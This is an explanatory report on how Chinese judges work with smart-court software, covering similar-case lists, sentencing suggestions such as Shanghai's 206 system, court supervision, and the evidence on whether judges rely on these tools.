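# Why Chinese judges trust or distrust algorithmic recommendations

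## What the software recommends and what judges must do with it

Judges in China work with software that finds past cases, proposes sentences, warns about unusual rulings and drafts parts of judgments. A court that works this way is officially called a "smart court" (智慧法院). *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) defines it as a court, physical or online, that conducts the judicial process on a digital platform. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, which also issues rules and policy for all lower courts, has promoted these systems alongside the judicial reforms that began in 2014. An algorithmic recommendation is any case, law, sentence, correction or text that such software proposes to a judge. Whether a judge acts on one depends partly on how good it is and partly on the judge's position in the court, because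 superiors often have a say before a ruling is issued.

### Who decides a case

Under the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of People's Courts of the People's Republic of China* (2018), a single judge or a panel hears each case. A panel has an odd number of members, at least three, and decides by majority. Some panels include lay members called people's assessors. Judges belong to specialised divisions, such as criminal or civil, each with a head. The court's president supervises the judges' work with the help of vice-presidents. Every court also has an adjudication committee of the president, the vice-presidents and senior judges. The committee decides how the law applies in major, difficult or complicated cases, and the panel must carry out its decision, even if no committee member attended the trial.

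Superiors can look into a pending case because the Chinese constitution gives judicial power to the court as an institution, while the court's judges exercise it in particular cases. In *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, a study of how court presidents and division heads supervise trials, Fan Chuanming (樊传明, 2024) reasons that a court with final responsibility for a judgment has both grounds and motive to watch the employees who write it.

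For decades that supervision took the form of a signature. Division heads and presidents signed off draft judgments in cases they had not heard. On paper they could only ask the panel to think again or send the case to the adjudication committee, but Fan argues that in practice the signature let them reject a panel's opinion outright. The SPC abolished the sign-off in 2015 and kept an exception for what it calls the "four types of cases". Finder and Papagianneas (2022), in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, set out the version in force since 2021:

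- cases that are major, difficult, complex or sensitive;
- mass disputes, or cases of wide public concern, that might affect social stability;
- cases whose outcome might conflict with rulings of the same court or a higher one in similar cases;
- cases in which someone has reported the judge for breaking the law.

In such a case, superiors may ask for progress reports, read the file, attend the hearing or refer the matter to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee, but they may not directly change the panel's decision. They must leave a record in the case file and on the case-handling platform, though lawyers who consult the file do not see it. The 2021 rules provide for software that identifies these cases, reminds the judge to report them and prompts superiors to supervise. A possible conflict with earlier rulings is enough to allow supervision, so a list of similar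 judgments can give superiors grounds to step in as well as inform the judge.

In 2023 the SPC began to promote a wider check, called read-and-check (阅核). After the judge or panel finishes a draft judgment, the platform forwards it to the division head or, in harder cases, to a vice-president or the president. The superior may correct the wording, but one who objects to the result has to ask the judges to reconsider or refer the case to a judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. The judgment cannot be printed until the superior clears it, so Fan regards the procedure as a firm veto, at least formally.

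Courts may exempt some kinds of case from read-and-check, including those in which "intelligent assistance" and similar mechanisms have already made rulings uniform, so software can also reduce the number of drafts that superiors read. Review by a superior is still an ordinary part of judging in China. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the national legislature, states that superiors read and checked 14.163 million cases in 2025. Chinese courts concluded 36.2 million cases that year. Comparing the two figures gives only a rough proportion, because the total includes some 10.5 million enforcement matters and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case.

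### Four kinds of output

A similar-case list shows a judge past judgments that the software rates as close to the current case. The High People's Court of Inner Mongolia, for example, uses a program called Faxin Zhitui. It extracts the basic facts of a case and returns a report with similar cases, relevant legal provisions and other cases involving the same parties, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice.

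Sentencing software bases its recommendations on the features of a crime. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as blood alcohol level and the amount of damage, and the program displays the average sentence in past cases with similar factors.

A deviation alert warns that a draft ruling differs from past rulings or from internal guidelines. At the High People's Court of Jiangsu, the platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence and issues a warning if the judge's sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold.

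Drafting software writes text for the judge to edit. The High People's Court of Hainan introduced a system that extracts the key facts from a case file and draws on previous rulings to help draft the judgment. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write the legal reasons too.

How these outputs could influence a judge depends partly on when they arrive. A case list or suggested sentence usually arrives while the judge is still deciding. An alert comes after the judge has reached a result, and the judge must then revise it or stand by it. Drafted reasons can come at either point, and a draft that arrives before the judge has decided may suggest what to decide.

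Judges may legally disregard a suggested sentence or a list of cases. In its 2022 guidance on AI, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice quotes, the Supreme People's Court wrote that "AI shall not make judicial decisions substituting for the judge" and gave users a right to opt out of the courts' AI services. The court repeated in March 2026 that AI has an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Since July 2020, however, judges have had to search for similar past judgments in certain kinds of case. Whoever decides a case is responsible for the ruling, whatever the software proposed.

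### What the Supreme People's Court wanted

The SPC had two main hopes for the software, which were speed and like rulings in like cases.

Chinese courts concluded 8.9 percent more cases in 2025 than in the year before, and the Supreme People's Court named "many cases, few people" among its unsolved problems. Courts therefore advertise the time their software saves. The Hainan court's system reportedly cut the time needed to write a judgment by 70 percent, but that figure does not show how much of the system's text judges kept or whether they read it carefully.

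Consistency is the older concern. In *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable* (2021), Yang, then a vice-president of the SPC, presented similar-case search as a way to unify the application of law. He paired it with Guiding Cases, judgments that the SPC selects and edits and that lower courts must consult and follow in similar cases. Papagianneas and Junius examined policy documents, reform plans, white papers and official press releases on smart courts, and found a strong emphasis on applying rules and procedures the same way in every case. They also argue that officials believe automation makes justice fairer because it helps the party-state intervene where it thinks necessary. These sources show what officials intended, which may differ from what judges do in practice.

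The Supreme People's Court wants all courts to work on a single national platform, and its account of the platform shows its wish for control. It expects the platform to reduce conflicting standards in similar cases and to let managers issue warnings during a case instead of supervising afterwards, as they used to. It adds that regions with more than six months of trial operation have lower rates of appeal and retrial petitions than the national average. This is weak evidence for the platform, since those regions may have had lower rates before they adopted it.

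These aims are in tension with the assistive rule. Software can make rulings more consistent only if some judges let it change their decisions, and it saves the most time when they check it least. Yet the SPC also insists that judges make the decisions and bear the blame for them. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a Leiden dissertation on the digitisation of Chinese courts from 2013 to 2022, argues that the reform's goals are contradictory but that people inside the Chinese system do not see them that way. A judge who is shown a suggested sentence still has to choose between these goals.

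### Trust, use and reliance

Studies of judges and software often merge three things under the word "trust". Stated trust is what judges say about a tool, for example that it is accurate or helpful. Use means opening it, searching with it or having its output on the screen. Reliance means letting the output change what they decide or write.

Suppose a judge gives two months' detention to every first-time drunk driver who caused no damage. The sentencing program opens with each file and displays an average sentence of three months in one case, two in the next and one and a half in the third. The judge looks at each number and imposes two months every time. The court would record the program as used in every case, and the judge might well call it helpful in a questionnaire. But the judge never relied on it, even in the case where the average matched the sentence. Conversely, a colleague who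 calls the program useless may still rely on it, raising a sentence from two months to three after glancing at the three-month average.

Whether a judge relied on the software depends on what the judge would have done without it. To test this, a researcher needs either a draft the judge wrote before seeing the output or a comparison between similar judges who did and did not see it. Agreement between the judge's decision and the software's recommendation is poor evidence of reliance, because in routine cases the judge would often have reached the same result anyway.

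Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to discount advice because a machine gave it, and "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Counting how often judges follow or reject software is not enough to show either one, because judges can have good reasons for both. A judge might close a list of similar cases because the cases really are different, or adopt a suggested sentence after working through the facts. Researchers could test fairly for aversion by giving two groups of judges the same advice and telling one group that it came from software and the other that it came from a colleague. They could test for automation bias by planting errors in the output and counting how many the judges catch.

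Most of the evidence on Chinese judges comes from interviews, questionnaires, judgment texts and data that court offices keep. Interviews are the best source for reasons, such as a fear of criticism or irritation with bad search results, but they reach few judges, who may be careful about faulting a system that their superiors promote. Questionnaires reach more people but measure only the trust and reliance that judges report. Judgment texts can show whether judges cite similar cases, or whether sentencing became more uniform after a court installed a program, but not what a judge read and left out. Many judgments are also not public. The Supreme People's Court counted 10.979 million that went online in 2025, less than a third of the number of concluded cases, though not every case ends in a judgment. Office data, such as logs of searches, alerts and revised drafts, are the closest record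 of what judges do. However, a search log alone proves only that a judge used the tool. Evidence of reliance requires drafts saved before and after the judge saw the output, which courts seldom show to outsiders.

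## Automatic lists of similar cases: why judges find them irrelevant

Similar-case push automatically gives Chinese judges a list of earlier decisions in similar cases. Some judges who tried it early on said that the cases were irrelevant. Judges have reason to want such a list, even though past judgments are not a formal source of law in China. Courts evaluate lower-court judges partly by how often higher courts reverse or amend their rulings. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025), a case study of precedent search in Chinese law, argues that this gives judges a strong incentive to follow earlier decisions.

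### How the software builds a list

In *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, a study of what AI can and cannot do for judges, the legal scholar Shuai Yinan (帅奕男, 2020) describes how these lists are produced. People first label old cases, marking in each criminal case who acted, what they did and what they did it to. A neural network learns from these examples to find the same elements in new files. When a case arrives, the program extracts its elements from documents such as the arrest approval and the search record. It then searches its database for the closest cases and presents them to the judge, along with relevant laws, SPC interpretations and Guiding Cases.

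Shuai stresses that this is more than keyword search, but the program still relies on wording and can make mistakes at each step. Surrendering to the police can reduce a sentence in China, so a useful list for a defendant who surrendered should include other defendants who did. If the file states that the suspect "voluntarily surrendered", the program will detect it. It may miss the surrender if the file instead records that the suspect's parents came with him to the police station, or that he ran there after his sister scolded him.

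Matching can fail even when extraction succeeds. Robbery in a home covers both intruders who enter to rob and those who enter to steal and then turn violent. Shuai argues that software has trouble telling these apart because they differ in the intruder's purpose and the order of events. It labels both "home robbery" and returns judgments that cite the same clause of the Criminal Law. A judge trying to determine what the intruder intended gets cases that have little in common beyond that clause. Shuai gives examples of such failures but doesn't report how often they occur.

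### Same words, different dispute

Judges find these lists irrelevant partly because developers have taught programs to look for similar facts. *LAiW* (2023), a set of tests for Chinese legal language models, includes a standard matching exercise in which the program receives three descriptions of facts, A, B and C, and must choose whether B or C is more like A. A program that does well at this has learned which stories resemble each other. But China Justice Observer's *How Chinese Judges Search for Similar Cases* (2020) reports that the SPC's definition requires similar cases to be alike in their facts, in the issues and in how the law applies.

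Suppose Chen sues Liu over 200,000 yuan. Chen sent the money by bank transfer, Liu promised in a text message to return it within a year, and Liu has paid nothing. Liu replies that the money was not a loan but an investment in Liu's noodle shop, which failed. The software offers the judge an older case, Zhao against Sun, with the same amount, a bank transfer, a text message promising to return the money within a year, and no payment. But Sun admitted borrowing the money and argued only that Zhao had sued too late.

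The two complaints are almost identical, but the older judgment is useless to Chen's judge because it is about when the time limit for suing began to run. The judge needs to know what evidence separates a loan from an investment. The most useful case might be one in which two cousins quarrelled over cash for a fishing boat, and the court had to decide, without any transfer or messages, whether one had lent the money or bought a share. That case shares few words with Chen's, so a program that compares wording would rank it low. And if the software builds its list from Chen's complaint alone, before Liu has replied, the list cannot take into account what the two sides disagree about.

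Researchers who build datasets for this task now score the two kinds of similarity separately. *MUSER* (2023), which uses private lending cases, rates each pair on legal facts, the focus of the dispute and the statutes. Zhao's case would score high on the facts but low on the dispute. For criminal cases, *LeCaRDv2* (2023) separates the key circumstances (what happened) from the key elements (the legal concepts those events fall under). It ranks a pair that shares only the elements higher than one that shares only the circumstances.

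Better design can narrow the gap. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance*, built a program that compares sentences from two cases by the articles of law they are likely to involve, and found that this worked better than comparing their ordinary meaning. Test designers still guard against mistaking shared vocabulary for legal similarity. *LexIssue* (2026), which tests whether language models can identify the legal issue in a Chinese civil case, tells graders to give one of the lowest scores to an answer that shares keywords with the correct one but uses wholly different legal logic. *ChJGBench* (2026) likewise tells graders to compare legal meaning, not just wording.

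### Hot in policy, cold in court

The best-known account of judges' reactions is *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold") by Zuo Weimin (左卫民, 2019), a law professor at Sichuan University. Zuo contrasted the excitement about legal AI in China with what was happening in courtrooms. The State Council had published a national AI plan in 2017, and technology companies were signing agreements with provincial courts. The number of Chinese articles on law and AI, at most 10 to 15 a year before 2016, had reached 288 in 2017.

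Zuo then visited courts in what he calls City C, Province S, to study their similar-case system. Some judges there told him that it could not find precisely similar cases. It also covered only a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and its cases were concentrated in certain years and missing from others. Many judges connected to the outside internet to use commercial search services instead. In Jiangsu, some judges in the lowest courts said they did not use the province's much-publicised "smart trial" system at all.

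Zuo does not state how many judges he spoke to, and his source for these findings is an article he published in 2018, so they describe an early generation of tools. They show that some judges complained, but not how common the complaints were. The judges' actions are more telling than their complaints, because they went to some trouble to search elsewhere with other software. Judges who simply disliked advice from machines, or who saw no point in past cases, would have closed the list and carried on.

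Clarke and Yuan's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts: Comments and Response* discusses a practice in which searchers give little weight to cases more than three years old. A list without recent cases could then be worthless to a judge even if every case on it were a good match.

Zuo gives four reasons for the poor reception. China had started late and had few specialists, since the best engineers preferred internet companies and finance. Its legal scholars had little training in statistics. The data was incomplete, and developers were applying general-purpose technology without adapting it to law. The last two reasons bear most directly on the judges' complaints. Courts had put most drunk-driving judgments online, but far fewer judgments on crimes by officials or lawsuits against the government. Published judgments also leave out the discussions in the panel and the adjudication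 committee, where the real reasons may lie, so even a program that matched two judgments perfectly might not show the judge why the earlier court decided as it did.

Few studies have asked judges about these tools, and those studies are local, so they cannot establish what percentage of judges nationwide find the lists useful. The larger surveys have asked other people. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* describes one such study, in which the law professors Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen surveyed roughly 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. These surveys cover public opinion of court technology but not how judges use lists of similar cases.

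Even a good questionnaire about trust could understate how much judges rely on past cases. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) summarises earlier research in which most Chinese judges said that past cases played only a marginal role in their decisions, yet some relied heavily on the cases they retrieved.

### What it costs to check a list

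A list of similar cases saves time only if the judge can quickly tell which ones are relevant. If the list has 20 results and the judge spends three minutes on each, barely enough to find the disputed point and see how the court resolved it, checking the list takes an hour. A judge who closes three cases a day would spend three hours a day checking lists.

Three cases a day, or about 750 a year, is more than most judges handle. *法官工作时间贫困感的前因及其司法决策后果的质性探究* (Zhang Nan 张南 et al., 2024), an interview study of judges who feel short of time, cites an average of 210 new cases per judge in 2019, and 409 per judge at one court in western China in 2016. At an hour per case, checking would take 26 eight-hour working days a year for the average judge and 51 at the busier court. That is still a lot of time to spend on a tool meant to save labour.

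Zhang and colleagues interviewed 51 people, some of them judges' assistants, in northern, central and southeastern China between April 2021 and August 2022. They asked about time, not similar-case software, but it seems fairly safe to infer from the answers that judges with too little time for the papers in their own cases are unlikely to read 20 judgments from other cases. One interviewee's court wanted cases closed in half the time the law allows. Another said they thought every day about how to finish a case instead of how to handle it well. An enforcement judge, whose job is to carry out judgments, admitted to reading only a small part of judgments that ran to 50 or 60 pages.

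Judges were already losing some patience with court software. Interviewees described platforms with confusing screens and unclear procedures, and one, quoted in the study's appendix, complained of having to click through confirmations all day. Judges receive similar-case lists through the same kind of system and may see them as one more thing to click away.

Hardly anyone would read all 20 results. A sensible judge would look at the top three, which takes nine minutes, and give up if none of them helped. If the case about the cousins' fishing boat is ranked fourteenth, Chen's judge will never see it. The ranking therefore matters more than whether a good case is somewhere on the list.

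A judge might give up on the tool after only a few useless lists. Suppose a helpful list saves an hour of research, and the judge starts with no idea how often lists help, so that any rate from never to always seems equally likely. After four useless lists in a row, the standard rule for updating such a belief puts the chance that the next one helps at one in six. Opening it would then save ten minutes of research on average, slightly more than the nine minutes it takes to check. After a fifth useless list, the chance drops to one in seven and the average saving to about eight and a half minutes, so the judge should stop. These numbers are made up, but a judge who has stopped opening the lists will not notice if they get better.

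Some judges can leave the search for similar cases to others. Yuan Ye, a former court intern, explains in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* (2022) that interns searched for cases and the judge's assistant usually reviewed the results before the judge saw them. A bad list then takes much less of the judge's time, though court staff still have to spend time on it. This arrangement also requires assistants, and an interviewee in the study by Zhang and colleagues described a team in which five judges shared three assistants.

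Besides ignoring good results, judges can rely on bad ones without checking them. In 2020, a prominent legal blogger alleged that at least 20 Chinese courts had cited an SPC opinion that did not exist (Sixth Tone, *Ordering the Courts*, 2020). The allegation suggests that courts sometimes copy references without looking them up, though it does not show that push software was to blame.

### Attempts at repair

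Five years after Zuo's article, people inside the courts were still describing similar problems. In *从经验理性到数字理性*, Xiao Kai, Ji Xiaotong and Niu Yuanhong (肖凯、及小同、牛元宏, 2024) examined push tools built into judges' software. All three worked at the Hongkou District People's Court in Shanghai, Xiao in its leadership and the others in its commercial and civil divisions. They found problems with the infrastructure, the processing of case information, the governance of the algorithms, and the way judges refer to and cite the cases they find. Their criticisms are more believable because they favour these tools and credit them with making justice fairer and more efficient.

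Citation is a different kind of problem from the others. Better data and matching would give a judge better cases, but the judge would still have to decide whether a case from an equal or lower court deserves any weight and whether to mention it in the judgment.

The engineers Xie Yongfeng, Yin Hua and Qiao Dan (谢永峰、尹华、乔丹, 2024) similarly concluded in *类案检索技术研究综述*, a survey of the technology, that China had many similar-case platforms but that most were at an early stage. They blamed a lack of stable algorithms that could explain their results. Explanations would also make the results quicker to check. If the software showed that it had chosen a case because the defendants in both cases denied that the money was a loan, the judge could accept or reject the match in seconds.

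The Hongkou article proposes rebuilding the data around the People's Court Case Database, which the SPC launched in late February 2024. Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* traces how cases enter it and the working rules that the SPC issued that May. The entry procedure partly answers the complaint about patchy data, since someone has decided that each case is worth consulting. It helps less with matching, because the judge or the software must still work out which case shares the disputed point, and a selective collection will more often have nothing on an unusual one. The Hongkou article appeared within months of the launch, so it offers no evidence that judges found their lists more relevant afterwards.

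Shanghai has also tried building tools for narrower jobs. *论数字法院* (Jia Yu 贾宇, 2024) describes "digital courts" that develop separate models for particular situations, from the bottom up. Jia is president of Shanghai's High People's Court and is promoting his own programme, but the approach makes sense as a way to avoid irrelevant results. Developers who build a model only for private loans can decide in advance that a denial of the loan matters and the size of the transfer usually does not. Language models, which Shenzhen's courts have adopted, may be able to draw such distinctions without a separate model for each type of dispute.

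### When a list is worth opening

Judges get the most from past cases when they do not already know the answer. Gu Peidong (顾培东, 2018), in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应*, described how judges and parties had begun to use earlier judgments of their own accord once courts put them online. He argued that this especially helped courts with difficult, complex and new types of case. By 2022, in *效力抑或效用*, he regarded the practice as normal and thought past cases were valuable largely for the experience they pass on, whether or not they are binding.

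The software also does worst in these cases. Shuai finds that it handles simple theft or bank-loan disputes, where a judge hardly needs help, but does poorly with new kinds of evidence and rights. One example is a dispute in Wuxi over who should control a couple's frozen embryos. There was no body of similar judgments for a program to find, and the appeal court reasoned from ethics, the feelings of the couple's bereaved parents and the special interests at stake.

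But a dispute that is new to one judge can be familiar to other courts. A judge in a small county may be hearing their first trademark case when courts in Shanghai have decided hundreds. The software then has many decisions the judge could learn from, so even an imperfect list could be worth the nine minutes.

Lists of similar cases should also help when courts disagree, provided that the lists show the disagreement. Shuai describes a period when some courts treated stealing virtual property, such as items in an online game, as theft and others treated it as illegally obtaining computer data. The push software chose cases by the charge in the indictment, so if the prosecutor had charged theft, the judge saw theft cases and none of the computer-crime rulings. Every case on such a list could look relevant, but the list left out the disagreement the judge had to resolve.

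### Is the tool at fault, or the judge?

Judges might also find the lists irrelevant because they expect the cases to match too closely. In a 2013 article summarised by China Justice Observer, SPC judge Yu Tongzhi argued that two cases need to match only in their "necessary facts", those on which the disputed point depends, as long as their other differences are not large enough to change the legal conclusion. China Justice Observer adds that Chinese judges have had little practice in reasoning by analogy, because they work mainly from statutes. Sun Haibo (孙海波, 2024), in *司法类案运用的困境及突破*, also thinks judges need to learn to assess similarity accurately, though he sees obstacles in ideas and institutions as well.

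Unrealistic expectations are not a very good explanation for the complaints Zuo collected. A database that covers a few provinces and skips whole years is defective whatever a judge expects of it. If expectations had been the main problem, commercial search should have disappointed these judges just as much, and they would have had little reason to keep using it. The problems with the early tools therefore lay mostly in the software and its data.

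Fixing those defects would not end the disagreement. Yu accepted that judges must use discretion in choosing which facts to compare, and two competent judges may choose differently. Yang Zhiwen (杨知文), in *数字司法的法律推理困境及其法理因应*, argues for a similar reason that courts cannot easily standardise similarity, and proposes a procedure for objecting to a finding that two cases are alike. Chen's judge might decide that the main question is who had to prove the loan rather than what a loan is. The fishing-boat case would then belong lower on the list, with a different case at the top.

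## Sentencing suggestions and Shanghai's 206 system: outputs without visible reasons

A judge who doubts a case on a recommended list can open it and read what the earlier court decided. A suggested sentence is harder to check because it is only a number. The software may give no reasons that a judge with a different number in mind could weigh or repeat in a judgment.

China has experimented with sentencing software for decades. *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (Ji 2021) traces these efforts to a research project that won state approval in 1986. In 1993 Zhao Tingguang, a law professor at Wuhan University, led the development of a criminal-law program that more than 100 courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted. The Zichuan District Court in Shandong caused an international stir in 2006 when it began calculating sentences by computer. Its president, Wang Jiandong, argued that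 judges in this rural, mountainous area often had little professional training and abused their discretion. Ji writes that people hoped technology would light up the black box of judicial discretion, but critics now call the software itself a black box.

### From the facts of a case to a number

The simplest programs do arithmetic that a judge could do by hand. The SPC's sentencing guidelines set how far circumstances such as a confession may raise or lower the sentence for common crimes, and a commercial program called Little Judge Bao applies them. The user ticks the charge, the facts and any aggravating or mitigating circumstances. In one example, the program starts from 66 to 69 months. It adds a month for the large sum of money involved, then takes off 60 percent for mitigating circumstances such as a guilty plea and compensation, which leaves 27 to 28 months.

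The user can follow these steps and change the percentages. But the guidelines in this example allow any reduction up to 60 percent, and the table includes no reason for choosing the maximum. A reduction of 30 percent would leave 47 to 49 months, about 20 months more than the maximum reduction leaves.

Other programs learn from past judgments. Developers supply thousands of old cases, each with its facts and the sentence the court imposed. The program predicts a sentence for each case, compares it with the actual one and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can predict a sentence for a new case. Developers don't have to write a rule such as "forgiveness by the victim takes off two months", and the effect of forgiveness may be spread over many weights and depend on everything else in the file.

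*Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) combines a formula based on sentencing logic with a neural network that detects influences missing from the guidelines. The combination predicted sentences for intentional injury more accurately than other known methods. A judge could explain the formula's part of the result but would struggle to explain what the network added.

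Shanghai's 206 system, which police, prosecutors and judges use for criminal cases, also learns from past judgments. Its name matches the date, 6 February 2017, when visiting Party leaders assigned the city's High People's Court to build it. Cui Yadong (崔亚东, 2017), then the court's president, described the project in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. The court worked with the technology company iFlytek, collected 16 million judgments and began a trial in May 2017 at six courts, six prosecutors' offices and 13 police departments. Much of the early work went into checking evidence, and "sentencing reference" was one of 13 functions Cui listed. By the end of October, the system held 65 cases and had recorded more than 63,000 clicks. Cui does not report how often a suggested sentence changed a judge's mind.

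Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, report that the system uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. The user enters the details of a case and gets similar cases and a predicted sentence. The system does not show how much each variable contributed to the prediction.

### Where the reasons go missing

Suppose the software suggests 14 months for a theft and the judge had 10 in mind. The extra four months might come from the value of the stolen goods, the defendant's lack of a job, or old judgments from a crackdown on theft. The judge might accept the first reason, should be wary of the second and would want to discard the third. But if the screen shows only "14 months", the judge cannot tell which of them added the time.

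One possible obstacle is that the model is too complex for anyone to explain. Cui calls deep learning, which uses large neural networks, the "core engine" of the 206 system. Such a network may have no single weight that represents unemployment. In *司法人工智能*, a legal analysis of the system, Liu Zifan (刘子凡, 2022) points out that publishing the algorithm would not help judges or defendants who lack the technical knowledge to understand it.

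Newer programs can write explanations, but these may not be the actual reasons for the sentence they suggest. *JPO* (2026), a method for training language models to predict charges and sentences, used explanations written by another language model. *XAI背景下司法人工智能的可解释性义务研究*, a study of the duty to explain judicial AI, objects to explanations that software produces after the fact. It argues that courts have a duty to be candid with people about the reasons they acted on, and that for the key steps of a judgment they should use only models whose workings people can follow.

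Secrecy is a separate obstacle, since a company can hide even a simple formula. Wu and Lin write that technology suppliers claim trade secrets, and Liu thinks the law would probably support a developer who refused to disclose the details. Courts could make disclosure a condition of the contract when they buy the software. The Shanghai courts sought some disclosure in their tender for the second phase of their "digital court", a newer system. They asked for software that lets judges view the rules for extracting the elements of a case and edit the results. A judge could then correct a wrong value for the stolen goods, but would still not know how many months the software added for it.

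Even full disclosure could not recover reasons that earlier judges never wrote down. Wu Yuhao (吴雨豪, 2021) studied judges' sentencing discretion in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, using nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic crimes. Which judge heard the case explained between 5 and 11 percent of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' usual sentences, while a small number departed from them markedly. No judgment gives the judge's greater strictness as a reason for the sentence, so a program trained on these texts will learn some judges' habits without any explanation of them.

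In *斡旋受贿精准量刑建议数字化的显示偏好理论面相*, Xie Chengtao and colleagues (谢铖涛等), three Hangzhou prosecutors and an academic, studied 293 judgments on officials who took bribes to use their influence over other officials. They found that the effect of a circumstance on the sentence could also vary with the sum of money involved, apparently because judges shared certain preferences. They concluded that developers should not simply fit an algorithm to past sentences.

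Unusual combinations of circumstances make this harder. The law sets out how single circumstances affect a sentence but not how to combine them. An early study of sentence prediction, Bai Jianjun's (白建军, 2016) *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, found more than 8,000 combinations in some 140,000 traffic cases. The average is about 17 cases per combination, and the rarer ones must have far fewer. Narrowing the range of discretion for each circumstance raised a measure of how determinate the sentences were from 30.5 to 51.1 percent, and controlling for how widely the cases varied raised it to 73.4 percent. Judges' sentences therefore follow patterns that software can learn, but those patterns don't by themselves justify punishing a particular person.

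Developers usually grade these programs by how closely their output matches the sentence the court imposed. If courts used to punish a crime too harshly, the program with the best score will recommend overly harsh sentences too. *JPO* notes that a widely used Chinese dataset rests on relatively old judgments, which may not reflect recent cases. Wang Yijue (王熠珏, 2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, warns more generally that an accurately predicted sentence may still be unjust.

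### Faster cases and more accepted recommendations

Wu and Lin studied the 206 system using fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases that prosecutors handled with AI took 23 percent less time to complete. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of those recommended without it. In their summary of the study, Wu and Lin do not state how many cases they compared, over what period, or how the cases with and without AI differed.

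The acceptance rates don't measure judges' trust in software, because the judges were accepting or rejecting prosecutors' proposals. Some may not have known that software had helped produce them.

The law also pushes judges to accept prosecutors' sentencing recommendations. Most Chinese criminal cases (87 percent, according to Wu and Lin) now go through the plea-leniency procedure, in which defendants admit guilt and accept punishment in return for a lighter sentence. Prosecutors must recommend a sentence in these cases, and since 2018 Article 201 of the Criminal Procedure Law has directed courts to "generally adopt" the recommendation, with some exceptions. In *论废止认罪认罚案件量刑建议的"一般应当采纳"条款*, Sun Changyong (孙长永, 2025) calls for repealing this clause because it blurs the line between prosecuting and judging.

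Prosecutors and judges may also settle the sentence before the trial. *Conflict or cooperation* (2025), a study based on more than 80 interviews with prosecutors and criminal judges, found that performance evaluations and the demand for efficiency led them to consult informally, so that judges could adopt the recommendation more easily and cases would close faster. If a judge has already agreed to 10 months over the telephone, accepting a 10-month recommendation doesn't show whether the judge trusts the software.

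The gap of about ten percentage points may be misleading even as a measure of how judges respond to prosecutors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges accept 80 percent of recommendations in simple cases and 55 percent in complex ones, with or without the software. If 83 percent of cases with AI are simple, the overall acceptance rate with AI will be about 75.8 percent. If only 42 percent of cases without AI are simple, the overall rate without AI will be 65.5 percent. These are almost exactly the two figures that Wu and Lin report.

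The same invented mix of cases can also account for the apparent time saving, even if the software saves no time. If a simple case takes six hours and a complex one eleven, the average is 6.85 hours for the cases with AI and 8.9 hours for those without, a difference of 23 percent.

Prosecutors may well have used the software more often in simple cases. Shuai found that such tools perform poorly in complex and novel cases, and a prosecutor who had noticed this might use the system for shoplifting but not for an unfamiliar kind of fraud. But the 2017 trial included homicide, and Wu and Lin expect Shanghai to use the system in all criminal cases. If it became routine, the cases without AI may be older, and any change in the law or in prosecutors' targets between the two periods would be hard to separate from the effect of the software. Comparing similar thefts from the same months would remove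 much of this doubt.

The software may still have raised the acceptance rate, even if judges did not trust it. A program trained on judges' sentences predicts the sentences they will give. If a prosecutor would have asked for 16 months and the software predicts 12, lowering the request to 12 makes a judge more likely to agree. Judges who never used the system, or who disliked it, would accept more recommendations because prosecutors were predicting their sentences more accurately.

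The precision of a recommendation could have a similar effect. In *Bindingness or Determinacy*, Lin and Li studied drunk-driving cases and found that whether prosecutors recommended an exact term or a range significantly influenced the sentence. If the software encourages prosecutors to ask for 12 months instead of 10 to 14, that could affect the sentence, whatever the judge thinks of AI.

### When the number comes first

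Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment close to the first number seen. Wu and Lin found it among prosecutors in their fieldwork. Once prosecutors had seen the software's recommendation, they had great difficulty moving away from it, even when the details of a case might justify a different sentence. Wu and Lin's summary does not include how many months anchoring added or removed.

This finding counts against the idea that people distrust a number because they cannot see the reasons for it. Wu and Lin think that prosecutors sometimes gave the software's number more authority than it deserved. People can find an unexplained number hard to resist because they can't see any reasoning to dispute. If the software had shown that it added four months because the suspect was unemployed, a prosecutor might have objected.

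Wu and Lin describe how prosecutors may show a defendant the system's output during plea negotiations, telling them that it predicts three to five years and that a guilty plea could secure the lower end. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. If the defendant agrees, the prosecutor sends the court a recommended sentence with the defendant's signed statement, so the judge may start from the system's prediction without ever looking at the software.

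Judges who do consult the 206 system may gain less than they think. Liu argues that when police and prosecutors review evidence with the same system, they are likely to reach similar conclusions, so the later review adds little. The same should hold for sentences. If a prosecutor recommends 14 months because the 206 system suggested it, and the judge checks the recommendation with the same system, a matching result doesn't independently support the recommendation.

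### Do judges discount what they cannot explain?

Judges are plausibly more resistant than prosecutors to sentencing suggestions, because a judge signs the judgment and may have to defend it to superiors or a higher court. If the software suggests 14 months, that output is not a legal reason, so a cautious judge might stay with the 10 months they know how to justify.

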